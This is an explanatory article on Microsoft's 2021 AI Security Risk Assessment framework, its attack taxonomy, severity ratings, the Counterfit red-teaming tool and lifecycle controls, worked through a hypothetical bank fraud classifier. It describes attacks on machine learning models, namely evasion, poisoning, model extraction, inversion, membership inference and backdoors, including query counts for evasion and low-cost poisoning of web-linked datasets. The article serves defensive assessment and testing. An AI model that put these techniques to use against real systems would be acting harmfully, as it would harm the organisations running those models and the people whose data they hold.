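# Microsoft's AI Security Risk Assessment Framework of December 2021

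## What Microsoft published and where it came from

The *AI Security Risk Assessment* is a guidance document that Microsoft released on 9 December 2021. It helps organisations check how well they protect their machine learning systems (programs that learn their behaviour from data) against deliberate attack. On the same day, Microsoft released a new version of Counterfit, an open-source tool for running published attacks against a model. The framework is also available on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation site.

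In its announcement, Microsoft called securing AI "a team sport" and wanted it to involve the researchers who design models, the engineers who build data and deployment pipelines, the security architects who set policy and the analysts who respond to incidents. The framework is intended for readers who already have some experience of security. In it, Microsoft advises organisations without a working information-security programme to build one before turning to AI.

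Microsoft wanted the framework to cover the whole life of an AI system, from data collection through deployment to backup and recovery, and to list the threats at each step with guidance on countering them. It also wanted organisations to be able to assess themselves by recording the current state of their security, comparing the controls they have with those they should have (a gap analysis), and tracking progress between assessments.

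A control is a safeguard or policy that an organisation should have in place. Under one of the framework's controls, the organisation should get its data from trusted sources and keep a current list of them. Each control has a threat statement describing what can go wrong without it. For this control, the threat is that data from untrusted sources could contain sensitive personal information or harm the model's performance.

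Microsoft took this approach from ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. ISO, which maintains the standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes a continuing cycle in which an organisation assesses its risks, plans safeguards, trains its staff, audits the results and improves. An annex lists controls for areas such as access, cryptography and incident management. Microsoft adapted the controls from the 2013 edition and mapped them onto the steps of building and running an AI system. ISO replaced that edition in 2022 with one that has 93 controls in four groups.

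### Five kinds of attack

The framework names five attacks, including evasion and poisoning. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. For example, researchers have changed a model's reading of an X-ray from normal to abnormal by adding noise to the image. Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In a test on data for setting doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, inserting malicious samples at a rate of 8 per cent changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients.

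The other three attacks reveal information about the model or its training data. Extraction copies a model's behaviour by sending it queries. Researchers recovered a credit-risk model on the BigML platform with 1,150 queries, within ten minutes. Inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs. With only a name and access to a face-recognition model, researchers rebuilt a face well enough for online workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy. An inference attack finds out whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

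*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) collects all of these cases except the last. Its example of inference is predicting which operation a patient had from their age, gender and hospital. This fits the paper's definition badly, because such a prediction does not by itself reveal whether the patient's record was in the training data.

Siva Kumar and colleagues class all five attacks as ones that do not violate the traditional notion of access or authorisation. The attacker sends queries or contributes data just as a legitimate user would. Passwords and firewalls do little against this, which is the main reason to think machine learning needs some security guidance of its own.

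### From the Security Development Lifecycle to the 2019 taxonomy

Microsoft's approach to AI security grew out of its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices built into every stage of making software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) traces this history from July 2001, when the Code Red worm exploited an error in a single line of code in Microsoft's web server. The following January, the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix every security bug it knew of. According to Microsoft's own history, the resulting practices became part of its development process in 2004. Reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent between two versions of its database software, though other changes between versions may explain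 part of the drop.

The first extension to machine learning came in 2019. Researchers had written more than 200 papers on attacks in two years, using inconsistent terms. Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* to try to standardize them. The taxonomy covers 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, such as a system failing to adapt to unfamiliar conditions. Microsoft tried out an early version with its own teams and 23 outside partners before publishing. In *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, Microsoft presented the taxonomy as the main document in a set, with two working documents based on it.

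One of the two, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), is a guide to threat modelling, the practice of examining a design to work out how an attacker could harm it. It is meant for security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlap. Much of it consists of questions for a design review, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" It also rates the severity of most attacks. Targeted poisoning is rated critical, and model stealing is rated important where the model does security work and moderate elsewhere. Membership inference has no security rating because Marshall and colleagues considered it a matter for privacy staff, but two years later the framework listed it with the other four attacks.

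The second working document is a bug bar, a scheme for ranking flaws so that incident responders know what to fix first. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) restricted it to malicious attacks, not unintentional failures. Their page now refers readers to a newer severity classification, which Microsoft (2023) introduced with three new categories of AI vulnerability. Microsoft (2026) describes the underlying lifecycle as expanding to cover security concerns specific to AI.

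### Interviews at 28 organisations

Most of the evidence that organisations needed such guidance comes from the 2020 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who interviewed 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Sixteen built their models with standard toolkits, ten relied on machine learning as a cloud service, and two built everything from scratch.

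The sample is small and lopsided. It has no startups, most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe, and 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. It was also drawn from organisations with fairly mature investments in machine learning. This bias probably makes the lack of preparation look smaller than it was, since a more ordinary sample would hardly have done better.

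All 28 said that AI security mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems and how to defend against them. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the top threat and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already secure against manipulation because companies like Google and Facebook had released them.

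The headline result has two versions. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations say they lack the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In the findings and the accompanying table, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The first figure may come from adding those three to the 22, but the authors do not explain it. The percentages are almost identical, at 89 and 88, but the first seems to count three organisations as lacking the right tools when it is not known whether they did. Only 22 of the 28, or 79 per cent, clearly said they lacked them.

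Microsoft used the first figure to introduce a catalogue of attacks in October 2020, again at the launch of Counterfit in May 2021, and again to open the framework. Others repeated it. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* gives it as 89 per cent. Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022* gives the number of companies taking steps to secure their systems as three of 28, which combines the three "yes" answers in the findings with the larger total.

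Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which one attack would hurt it most. The table shows the votes alongside the attacks' names in the taxonomy and the framework.

| Name in the framework | Name in the 2019 taxonomy | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Poisoning attack | 10 |
| Extraction | Model stealing | 6 |
| Inversion | Model inversion | 4 |
| Inference | Membership inference | 3 |
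| Evasion | Perturbation attack | 2 |
| (no separate name) | Backdoor ML | 4 |

The votes and the paper's breakdown by sector both total 29, one more than the number of organisations. This is probably a small error, and it doesn't affect the ranking. Poisoning received the most votes by a clear margin. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect this was because respondents remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that hostile users corrupted in 2016 through their conversations with it. A financial technology firm in the study worried about the same kind of attack on its recommendations to customers.

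The framework's five named attacks do not include backdoors, which as many organisations feared as feared inversion. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular sticker on a stop sign. The framework also does not name the taxonomy's supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a ready-made model before the victim downloads it, although Microsoft says its controls take AI supply chains into account.

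### The Threat Matrix and ATLAS

The interview study identified several gaps, including the lack of a searchable catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Security analysts already had one for conventional intrusions, ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed extending it to machine learning. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with 11 other organisations, which MITRE lists as including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto. They copied the layout of ATT&CK so that analysts would not have to learn a new one, and filled it with techniques that Microsoft and MITRE had found effective against systems in real use.

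In spring 2021 the partners released version 2.0 of the catalogue and renamed it ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE's Christina Liaghati told Eidson that the catalogue needed a stronger name for more of the community to adopt it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now has monthly releases and wider coverage of language models and AI agents, and they thank Microsoft among the contributors.

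The framework's reference list includes the taxonomy, the threat-modelling guide and the bug bar, and the framework refers assessors to the taxonomy to learn how attacks work. The list does not include the Threat Matrix or ATLAS, although Microsoft recommended ATLAS to security analysts in its announcement the same day. It also does not include the interview study, which is the source of the framework's opening statistic.

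### Why Microsoft adapted existing practice

Microsoft names four groups whose staff worked on the framework: Azure Security, from its cloud business; the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of vulnerabilities in its products; Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, an internal initiative; and Aether, its committee on AI ethics and engineering.

"We did not want to invent a new process," Microsoft wrote in the announcement. It explained that security professionals were already overwhelmed and that the practices they knew could be adapted to the new attacks. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who co-wrote the taxonomy, both working documents and the interview study, told Dark Reading that the people who have to secure these systems "cannot be expected to get a Ph.D. in machine learning", so his team used language they already knew.

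Microsoft also argued that relying too much on academic adversarial machine learning oversimplifies the problem in practice, because a company has to secure the whole supply chain and management of its AI systems as well as the model. This claim has decent support. Marshall and colleagues had already judged it easier to compromise the software underneath a model than to attack the learning itself. Microsoft had found that attackers combine familiar techniques such as phishing with attacks on the model. In an interview that MITRE published alongside the Threat Matrix, MITRE's Charles Clancy thought that people often overstate the risks of AI and that it is typically not an adversary's first way in. Model-level defences were also weak at the time. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical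 basis, because attackers broke each new defence so easily.

The case against a familiar format comes from Microsoft's own earlier work. When Siva Kumar and colleagues showed software developers and lawyers a machine learning failure, these readers often mistook it for a conventional attack such as data theft, and they took care to explain the differences in their taxonomy. A familiar format could encourage the same mistake. A team might check access rights and network rules and still have no defense against a paying customer who copies the model through valid queries. Microsoft objected to overreliance on the academic work, however, and still borrowed from it. The framework's guidance on training includes adversarial retraining, in which engineers train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them.

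## Rating the risks and testing a model with Counterfit

The advice to build a security programme first is especially important for the ratings, because they depend on decisions already made as part of that programme. For example, Microsoft assumes that a system or data of critical concern before anyone added machine learning is still of critical concern afterwards. An organisation that has never classified its data has no earlier classification to use.

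To set priorities, the organisation gives each control a severity rating based on how much its absence would hurt the business. It can also accept the risk of going without a critical control and use a compensating one instead.

### Five levels of severity

Microsoft suggests criteria for five severity levels. The criteria describe the model and its data, although the organisation is rating controls. The simplest solution is to give each control the severity of the model it protects, but Microsoft does not state this explicitly.

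| Level | Data | Use of the model, or effect of a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Sensitive personal data, classified data, or data under compliance rules | Business-critical use where a compromise would do great damage to operations; possible physical harm or death; critical infrastructure such as water, power or health |
| High | Sensitive personal data, confidential information, or other data the organisation considers critical | Business-critical use; large but limited effect on operations |
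| Medium | A subset of training data that contains sensitive types of data | Non-critical but business-facing use; consequences for models in production; a model outside production that has information about production models |
| Low | Data not in use in production | A model outside production that has no information about production models |
| Informational | Unclassified data from a vetted source | A model outside production |

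A hypothetical bank uses a classifier to score every card payment for signs of fraud and block the most suspicious ones. The bank trained it on several years of customers' payments, and it receives card data with each new payment. Microsoft names PCI, the payment-card industry's security rules, among the compliance rules that make a model critical, so on that reading the classifier is critical.

A second assessor could defend a rating of "high". Both levels list sensitive personal data and business-critical use in the same words, but they differ in whether the damage would be large or "large but scoped". If the bank could fall back on fixed rules for a few days while it repaired the classifier, the damage would arguably be scoped. This assessor might add that the bank replaces card numbers with random tokens before the data reaches the classifier, so the payment-card rules no longer apply.

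When a model fits more than one level, the bank could always choose the highest, though Microsoft gives no such rule. Every model that handles sensitive personal data would then be critical, and that criterion under "high" would never determine a rating. Because most of a bank's models use customers' financial records, nearly all of them would be rated critical, and the bank could no longer use the ratings to set priorities. The levels also overlap at the bottom of the scale. A prototype that has no information about production models, and that engineers trained on vetted, unclassified data, fits both "low" and "informational".

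Microsoft also says that a compromise is likely to be less severe if the model is an off-the-shelf one with no other input, depending on where the organisation uses it. It adds that differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model, can reduce the impact of a compromise but does not make the system, its data or the model any less critical. The bank therefore could not use differential privacy to justify rating its classifier a level lower.

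### Likelihood and impact

Microsoft's framework bases likelihood on how available the model is to an attacker and how available the attack techniques are. The techniques for attacking the bank's classifier are widely available, since anyone can download published attack methods, and several of them work on the kind of data found in payment records. The model itself is much less available, because outsiders cannot query it as they would a public web service. They can only make payments and watch which ones go through.

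Microsoft does not explain how to combine the two parts. It seems more sensible to base the likelihood on the scarcer one than to average them, since an attack method is useless without a model to try it on. The likelihood is then low rather than medium. But that rating depends on the bank's network. Microsoft warns about an attacker who compromises an internet-facing system and works backwards through the pipeline. An intruder who got from the bank's payment gateway to the server running the classifier could send it as many queries as they liked.

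To lower the likelihood of an attack, Microsoft recommends reducing the attack surface, making sure that logs and alerts work, and keeping supporting systems up to date. Its examples are restricting access to endpoints, dividing the network into segments and limiting the rate of queries. These measures mostly affect access to the model, which an organisation can control even though it cannot withdraw a published attack.

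The guidance on impact is less detailed. Impact means the effect on the organisation. Microsoft suggests that assessors consider what each attack could do through the models in production, but doesn't define low, medium or high impact. For the bank, evasion means that fraudulent payments go through and somebody has to cover the loss. Inference would do much less harm, because finding a customer's payments in the training data reveals little more than that the person banks there.

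### The sample matrix

To get organisations started, Microsoft provides a basic matrix with ratings for five types of attack. The first four columns below reproduce it. The two score columns are this reference's own calculation, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Likelihood × impact | × exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | High | Low | High | 3 | 9 |
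| Evasion | High | Medium | High | 6 | 18 |
| Inference | Medium | Medium | Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Inversion | Medium | High | Medium | 6 | 12 |
| Poisoning | Low | High | Low | 3 | 3 |

Microsoft's severity matrix has no column for severity and no rule for combining its columns. It also doesn't define exploitability, which has the same rating as likelihood in every row. This may be because exploitability is just the availability of techniques, which is already one of the two factors in likelihood.

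The order of the attacks depends on the rule used to combine their scores. Multiplying likelihood by impact puts evasion and inversion joint first, inference third, and extraction and poisoning joint last. Multiplying by exploitability as well, which amounts to counting likelihood twice, puts evasion alone in first place and moves extraction up to third, ahead of inference. Adding likelihood and impact gives evasion and inversion 5 each and the other three attacks 4 each, so inference no longer ranks above extraction and poisoning.

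Evasion ranks first or joint first under all three rules, and poisoning ranks last or joint last. An organisation that used the sample unchanged would therefore leave poisoning until the end, even though it was the attack that organisations in Microsoft's interview study feared most.

The bank would have good reasons to change several ratings. It would probably raise the impact of evasion to high, since the classifier's purpose is to stop fraud. The low impact rating for extraction is also hard to defend, because thieves with a copy of the classifier could test payments on it without the bank noticing. Poisoning may be more likely than the sample suggests if the bank regularly retrains the classifier on recent payments. A fraudster could make many small purchases that nobody disputes, and the classifier might learn to treat the pattern as normal.

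### How much depends on the assessor

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, object that the scoring logic in Microsoft's framework is fixed and that results often depend on how the assessor interprets the material. They rate the Microsoft framework's dependence on the assessor as medium to high, slightly better than the "high" they give to the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and to the machine learning principles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

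The complaint about fixed scoring is mostly wrong. Microsoft advises organisations to bring together security architects, machine learning engineers and red team members to fill in their own similar matrix, and the sample contains no scoring logic. But this freedom strengthens the other complaint. Two teams at the bank could follow the instructions faithfully and set different priorities for the same classifier, and the framework offers no way to tell which was right.

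Huang and colleagues propose basing the ratings on evidence. For each control, an assessor checks specified places, such as the file that sets the versions of a project's software components, and gives a score from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest) using a written rubric. A program then rates the feasibility of each attack technique in the ATLAS catalogue. If a defence classed as essential against a technique under the rules scores 0, that technique automatically gets the highest feasibility rating. The system's owner still judges the impact.

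To check the rubric, two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects. They agreed exactly on 60 per cent of the 30 scores and were within one level of each other on 96.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues' table of scores shows that in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. Because a 0 can move a technique straight to the highest level, there is some reason to doubt their view that such small differences are unlikely to dominate the results.

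Even with a detailed rubric and specified evidence, the assessors disagreed on two in five scores. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the exercise with Microsoft's framework, so there is no comparable figure for it. Assessors would probably disagree more often with Microsoft's framework, since it has neither a rubric nor a list of evidence for the ratings. The bank could reduce disagreement with little effort by having two people rate the classifier separately and write down the evidence for each rating before they compare.

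### How Counterfit works

A test can supply some of that evidence. Counterfit began as a collection of scripts that Microsoft's AI red team had written, each to attack one model. Microsoft developed them into a general tool for attacking many systems, and by the time of the release it was routinely using the tool on its own production services. Will Pearce, who led the red team, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar announced the open-source version on 3 May 2021, according to The CyberWire's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*.

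Most of Counterfit's attacks come from other people's software. The first release let users run two existing libraries with a single set of typed commands: TextAttack, for models that process text, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had created and given to the Linux Foundation. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) likened Counterfit to Metasploit, a program that security testers use to run known attacks on ordinary software. Microsoft intended the similarity so that security staff would find the commands familiar.

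A test has three parts. The target is a short piece of code that connects Counterfit to a model. It loads sample inputs and passes each one to the model to get a prediction. The model can run in any cloud, on the organisation's own machines or on a small device. The attack is an algorithm from one of the libraries and must suit the target's type of data. The log records what the attack did, so engineers can study how the model failed.

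Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* describes a test of Counterfit's first release. The target was a classifier that recognises huskies, and the sample was a picture of a plush rabbit, which the classifier rated 2 per cent likely to be a husky. The tester ran an attack called HopSkipJump with the default settings. It quickly produced an altered picture, but the alterations were heavy. Some of the other attacks crashed.

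HopSkipJump needs no access to a model's internals. It finds an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original input, checking at each step that the model still gets it wrong. This takes many queries because the algorithm can use only the model's answers to work out which way to move.

In December 2021, Microsoft added extraction, inversion and inference attacks to Counterfit, along with attacks that use the model's internals. It also added common corruptions that a picture might undergo in ordinary use, from a library called AugLy, and support for web pages and Windows programs as inputs. The December announcement said the first release had offered only evasion attacks, but in May Microsoft had promoted the tool as a way to "evade and steal AI models", a phrase Redmondmag repeated. The December description is probably the accurate one, since Embrace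 The Red also found that the first release concentrated on evasion.

Coverage still depends on the type of data. The guide to Microsoft's *Counterfit* on GitHub lists 13 attacks for tabular data, such as the bank's payment records. Nine are evasion attacks, two are extraction, one is inference and one is inversion. All 19 attacks it lists for text are evasion attacks, so a company testing a text classifier with this list could check only one of the five rows in the sample matrix.

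### Testing a fraud classifier

Counterfit comes with a credit-card fraud model as a practice target. In the demonstrations that Dheekonda of Microsoft revised, the goal is to find out roughly how many queries the HopSkipJump attack needs to evade this model. That number helps an assessor judge how likely a successful attack is. A thief might manage a ten-query attack with a few stolen cards, but the bank has a good chance of noticing one that takes thousands.

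In another of these demonstrations, HopSkipJump altered an image of a handwritten 5 so that a digit-recognition model read it as a 3. The attack took 24,552 queries and 7.6 seconds. The model was 99.9 per cent confident in the correct answer before the attack and 99.8 per cent confident in the wrong one afterwards. An earlier version of the demonstration recorded 32,125 queries for the same digit, so a single count is only a rough guide. Users can adjust the attack's settings to reduce the number of queries, and a careful assessor would report the lowest count found.

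The bank then has to compare that count with its own defences. A tester can send several thousand queries a second to a model on a test machine. On the live system, each query is a card payment, and the bank may freeze a card after a handful of refusals. A high count together with a strict limit supports a low rating for likelihood. The same count would do little to support that rating if an intruder could reach the classifier's server directly. The assessor has to make this judgement without help from the framework, which has no rule for turning a test result into a rating and does not mention Counterfit by name.

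Microsoft suggests repeating the same attacks regularly to establish a baseline and measure progress as engineers fix weaknesses. The bank could also compare Counterfit's log with its own alerts to check whether its monitoring detected the attack.

However, a good result is weaker evidence than it appears. Published evasion attacks change the numbers that a model receives, and a thief may have no way to produce those numbers with a real payment. The thief can choose the amount and the shop, for example, but cannot change the cardholder's spending history. In Microsoft's release announcement, Matilda Rhode, a security researcher at Airbus, called it vital to understand which of these attacks can work in practice.

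For card fraud, Lunghi found that testing with existing attacks is "not a viable approach". When the test accounted for the specifics of fraud detection, a naive attack based on random samples did better than every published method tried. A classifier could resist every attack in Counterfit and still let through a thief who tries payments at random. The bank would need to add such an attack itself, which Counterfit allows, and restrict every attack to changes that a thief could actually make.

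Counterfit does not cover poisoning, one of the five attacks in Microsoft's own matrix. Microsoft's December announcement lists the other four, which are evasion, inversion, inference and extraction. The underlying library already covered poisoning before Counterfit's release, in the version that IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes. The more likely reason for the omission is that Counterfit attacks finished models, while a poisoning test has to corrupt training data, train a new model and compare it with the old one. The bank would have to run a poisoning test separately or judge the risk from how it controls its training data.

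## Checking the controls, from data collection to recovery

Microsoft's framework covers training data in more detail than any other part of an AI system. The version on Microsoft Learn has 16 controls in seven technical areas. Eleven apply before deployment, with five on data collection, two on data processing and four on model training. Two more cover deployment, and monitoring, incident management and business continuity have one each.

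### The form of an entry

Microsoft uses the control on data sources as its worked example. The entry starts with the objective of protecting the integrity of the data that goes into trained models. The threat statement and the control follow. The control allows case-by-case exceptions to the rule on trusted sources. The guidance offers ways to meet the control without naming products, so that organisations can choose their own solutions. On the Learn page, only data collection and data processing have objectives, and each objective covers its whole area.

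Microsoft prints the data sources entry twice, with different wording. The version in the assessment requires management to approve an untrusted source and someone to document it. The version in the worked example mentions approval but not who gives it, and has no rule about documentation. Only the example warns about copyrighted material. An assessor should use the version in the assessment and add the copyright warning.

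Microsoft does not explain what evidence would show that a control is in place. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) repeats a useful checklist by Barnard and Von Solms, who ask whether a control exists and functions, works without errors, and achieves what the security policy intended. A list of trusted data sources passes the first check if it exists and is in use. To pass the others, it has to match the data that engineers use and keep bad data out.

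An eighth area, machine learning security policies, which Microsoft classes as administrative, has no controls on the Learn page. An assessor can partly fill the gap from the other areas, which rely on the organisation having policies on data protection, classification, asset management and access. The bank could collect these policies and check whether they cover its models and training data. The drafting faults described here are those of the Learn page, because Microsoft also distributes the framework as a PDF, whose wording may differ.

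### Data collection

The assessor compares the list of data sources with the data used in the latest training run. Any dataset missing from the list is a finding. The assessor should also ask when somebody last checked each source, because a trusted source can change hands. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes how this happens with public datasets that consist of links to websites. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the content behind its links. It often costs attackers only about $1,000, and in some cases $60, to gain control of enough of a dataset to poison it.

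Another guideline, "Inference data used to train a model shouldn't be implicitly trusted", matters more to the bank. Inference data means the inputs that a model receives in use. For the bank, this includes the recent payments it uses to retrain the classifier, and a fraudster may have made some of those payments to poison the classifier. The assessor needs to know how the bank checks payments before adding them to the training set.

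An assessor can easily check the control on sensitive data types by picking one dataset and looking for a classification label, an access policy, licence information, descriptive statistics, the source and the collection date.

The data storage controls are mostly ordinary IT security applied to datasets. For example, development accounts should have no access to production databases, and training data should not be exposed to the internet. A bank that passes payment-card audits probably already has most of the evidence. The assessor mainly has to check that those audits included the machines data scientists use, since Microsoft warns that data science may need resources outside a strict compliance boundary.

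The remaining two controls, on data access and data integrity, rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one payment record changes it. Microsoft wants organisations to track datasets and their hashes in a central place, verify the hash before using a dataset, and get management's approval for every change. The requirement to verify hashes is under data access, but the guidance there covers only accounts and logs. The guidance on hashes is under data integrity, so the assessor has to read the two entries together.

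An assessor can test the hash check by altering one record in a copy of the training set and starting a training job on it. If the job runs, nothing is checking the hash. The assessor should also find out who can edit the stored hashes, because someone who can change both the data and its hash can hide the change. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision digitally, and that organisations record changes in a ledger that allows additions but no edits.

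Hashes protect data only after the bank has approved it. If the poisoned payments were already in the data when the bank computed the hash, the hash will still match.

### Data processing

The control on processing pipelines starts with ordinary precautions. Engineers should move only the data they need out of the secure production environment, and each should use a separate account so that the organization can tell who took which data.

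The part specific to machine learning is that an organisation should be able to trace each model back to its training data and keep a complete copy of that data. The assessor can ask for the exact dataset used to train the classifier now in production, with a matching hash. A database query that returns roughly the same payments is not enough, because customers may have disputed some of them since then, changing their labels. Keeping a full copy could conflict with a duty to delete customers' records. Microsoft does not discuss this conflict, so the bank would have to settle it with its privacy staff.

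The second control, "dataset aperture", concerns subsets of data, such as one month's payments. The sentence that should state the control is grammatically incomplete, but the guidance is clear. A subset counts as a dataset, so it needs the same metadata as its parent and its own review for sensitive content. This makes sense because a subset can be more revealing than the whole. Someone's presence in a file of confirmed frauds shows that they were a victim, whereas their presence in the bank's full payment history reveals little about them.

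If an organisation finds that it trained a model on untracked data, Microsoft wants it to withdraw the model from production until it can match the model to a known dataset. This is the harshest measure in the assessment. A bank is unlikely to switch off its fraud protection over missing records, and going back to an earlier, documented version of the model would be more realistic.

Microsoft also mentions the danger of giving feedback too much weight. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing the rules in fraud-detection systems, gives an example from two online merchants. Training on payments that the system declined automatically creates a feedback loop. Nobody may ever find out whether those payments were fraudulent, so the next model can learn the last one's mistakes. The researchers left these payments out of training and validation but kept them for testing. At the bank, the assessor could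 ask how many fraud labels came from customers or analysts and how many from the classifier itself.

### Model training

The control on model design is close to ordinary software practice. A responsible person reviews the training code, and management approves the choice of model early on. One guideline mistakenly calls for unapproved uses of models to be "documented and enforced", when Microsoft presumably wants organisations to enforce the ban on them.

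Under the control on model training, organisations should choose models using tests that simulate the drift and attacks they expect in use. Simulating drift means training on earlier data and testing on later data. If the bank split its payments at random, it could train the classifier on June's payments and test it on May's. The classifier would already have learned fraud patterns that had not yet appeared in May, so its test results would overstate how well it would perform in use.

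Card fraud detection also requires a gap between the training and test sets, because banks learn about fraud late. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses one week of payments for training, skips a week and tests on the next. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a real system, only 1 per cent of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30 per cent within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days. Without a gap, the classifier would be trained on labels the bank would not yet have had. The assessor can check all of this from the first and last dates in each set.

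The next control, model selection, includes a guideline that appears to conflict with keeping the data in time order. Microsoft recommends K-fold cross-validation, in which engineers divide the data into several parts and test on each part in turn after training on the rest. In its usual form, most of the tests use a model trained partly on later data. The Fraud Detection Handbook offers an alternative, prequential validation, which repeats the time-ordered test several times, moving the training and test sets further into the past each time. The bank still gets several results to compare, which is the main benefit of K-fold.

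The model selection control requires regularisation, meaning any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The same chapter illustrates the danger using decision trees (models that sort payments through a series of yes-or-no questions) on simulated data. A tree up to 50 questions deep scored perfectly on its training data and had the best validation result on AUC, a common measure that reflects how often a model ranks a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one. But on average precision, which reflects how many of the flagged payments are really fraudulent, it scored only 0.31 on later payments. The tree with the best average precision in validation scored 0.56. The assessor should therefore ask which measure the engineers used and why. The last guideline under this control, "Ensure that processes exist", is impossible to assess because it doesn't specify which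 processes.

Microsoft also recommends adversarial retraining. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, this is the most widely used defence for models that work on tables of data, but it is hard to make a model robust this way and keep it accurate on ordinary inputs. The bank should therefore measure how well the classifier handles ordinary payments before and after retraining.

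*Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that subtle changes to card-payment data can fool fraud models. But the attacks used in retraining, like those used in testing, can be unrealistic, partly because many methods were developed for images. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that HopSkipJump, the attack in Counterfit's fraud demonstration, distorted tabular data heavily and produced invalid values. A constrained version followed the logic of the data and took little extra time. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of robustness tests for fraud and credit models, lists the constraints that matter: the range of each feature, the valid categories, which features an attacker can change, and how features depend on each other. An assessor should look at some of the retraining examples and check whether a thief could produce them with a card. If not, the bank may be making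 its model less accurate to stop attacks that nobody can carry out.

The versioning control reads: "Models are continuously retrained as new training data flows into training pipelines." This describes many models but doesn't set a requirement, so a bank that retrained every night and overwrote the old model would pass if the control were taken literally. The threat statement makes clear that the purpose is to be able to find the model involved in an incident. In the guidance, every training run produces a new version number, with a label such as "prod" or "dev" to separate models in use from those in development. The assessor can pick a payment from three months ago and ask the engineers to load the version that scored it. This works only if the bank logs the version number with each decision, which Microsoft does not mention.

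### Deployment, monitoring and recovery

Under security testing, Microsoft says models in production should be "adequately secured" but does not define the term. The first guideline describes a failure instead of a practice: "Formal acceptance testing criteria haven't been defined and documented for new AI systems". Anyone who ticked this line on a checklist would be marking a missing control as met. Microsoft presumably meant the opposite, so the assessor asks for pass criteria written down before the test. For the classifier, one criterion might be a minimum number of queries before an evasion attack succeeds. Microsoft also recommends automated tools, which could include Counterfit, and a test environment that closely resembles production.

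Despite its heading, the "security and compliance review" control covers network defences, namely gateways, segmentation and secure remote access. The bank's network team can supply the evidence. The classifier's low likelihood rating depends on these defences.

Monitoring is mostly ordinary IT security as well. Organisations should log activity consistently across storage, pipelines and production servers, and review the logs regularly. Microsoft gives no advice on which changes in a model's behaviour should worry organisations. NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, and that sudden, dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first filter, but if a fraudster poisoned the data over several months, the resulting changes would look like drift.

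The incident management control is to collect security logs in a central location, but the threat statement is that analysts have no formal playbook to follow. The bank could easily have either central logs or a playbook without the other, so the assessor should check for both. The guidance lists 12 kinds of incident to report, from loss of equipment to access violations, but none is specific to machine learning, so the bank would have to add poisoning and model theft.

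Business continuity has a similar gap, since Microsoft's overview says this area covers model theft but the entry only requires that systems can recover after an incident. The guidance is to list critical AI assets, write a recovery plan for attacks on them and test it regularly. Poisoning makes recovery harder because the latest backup may contain the poisoned model. Engineers need to find the last version from before the attack, along with clean data for retraining. A rehearsal of these steps is the best evidence that they can recover the system.

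### A gap analysis of the fraud classifier

The table shows an example of a short gap analysis for the hypothetical bank. The owners it lists are the kinds of staff Microsoft expected to take part, although the framework has no rule for assigning owners.

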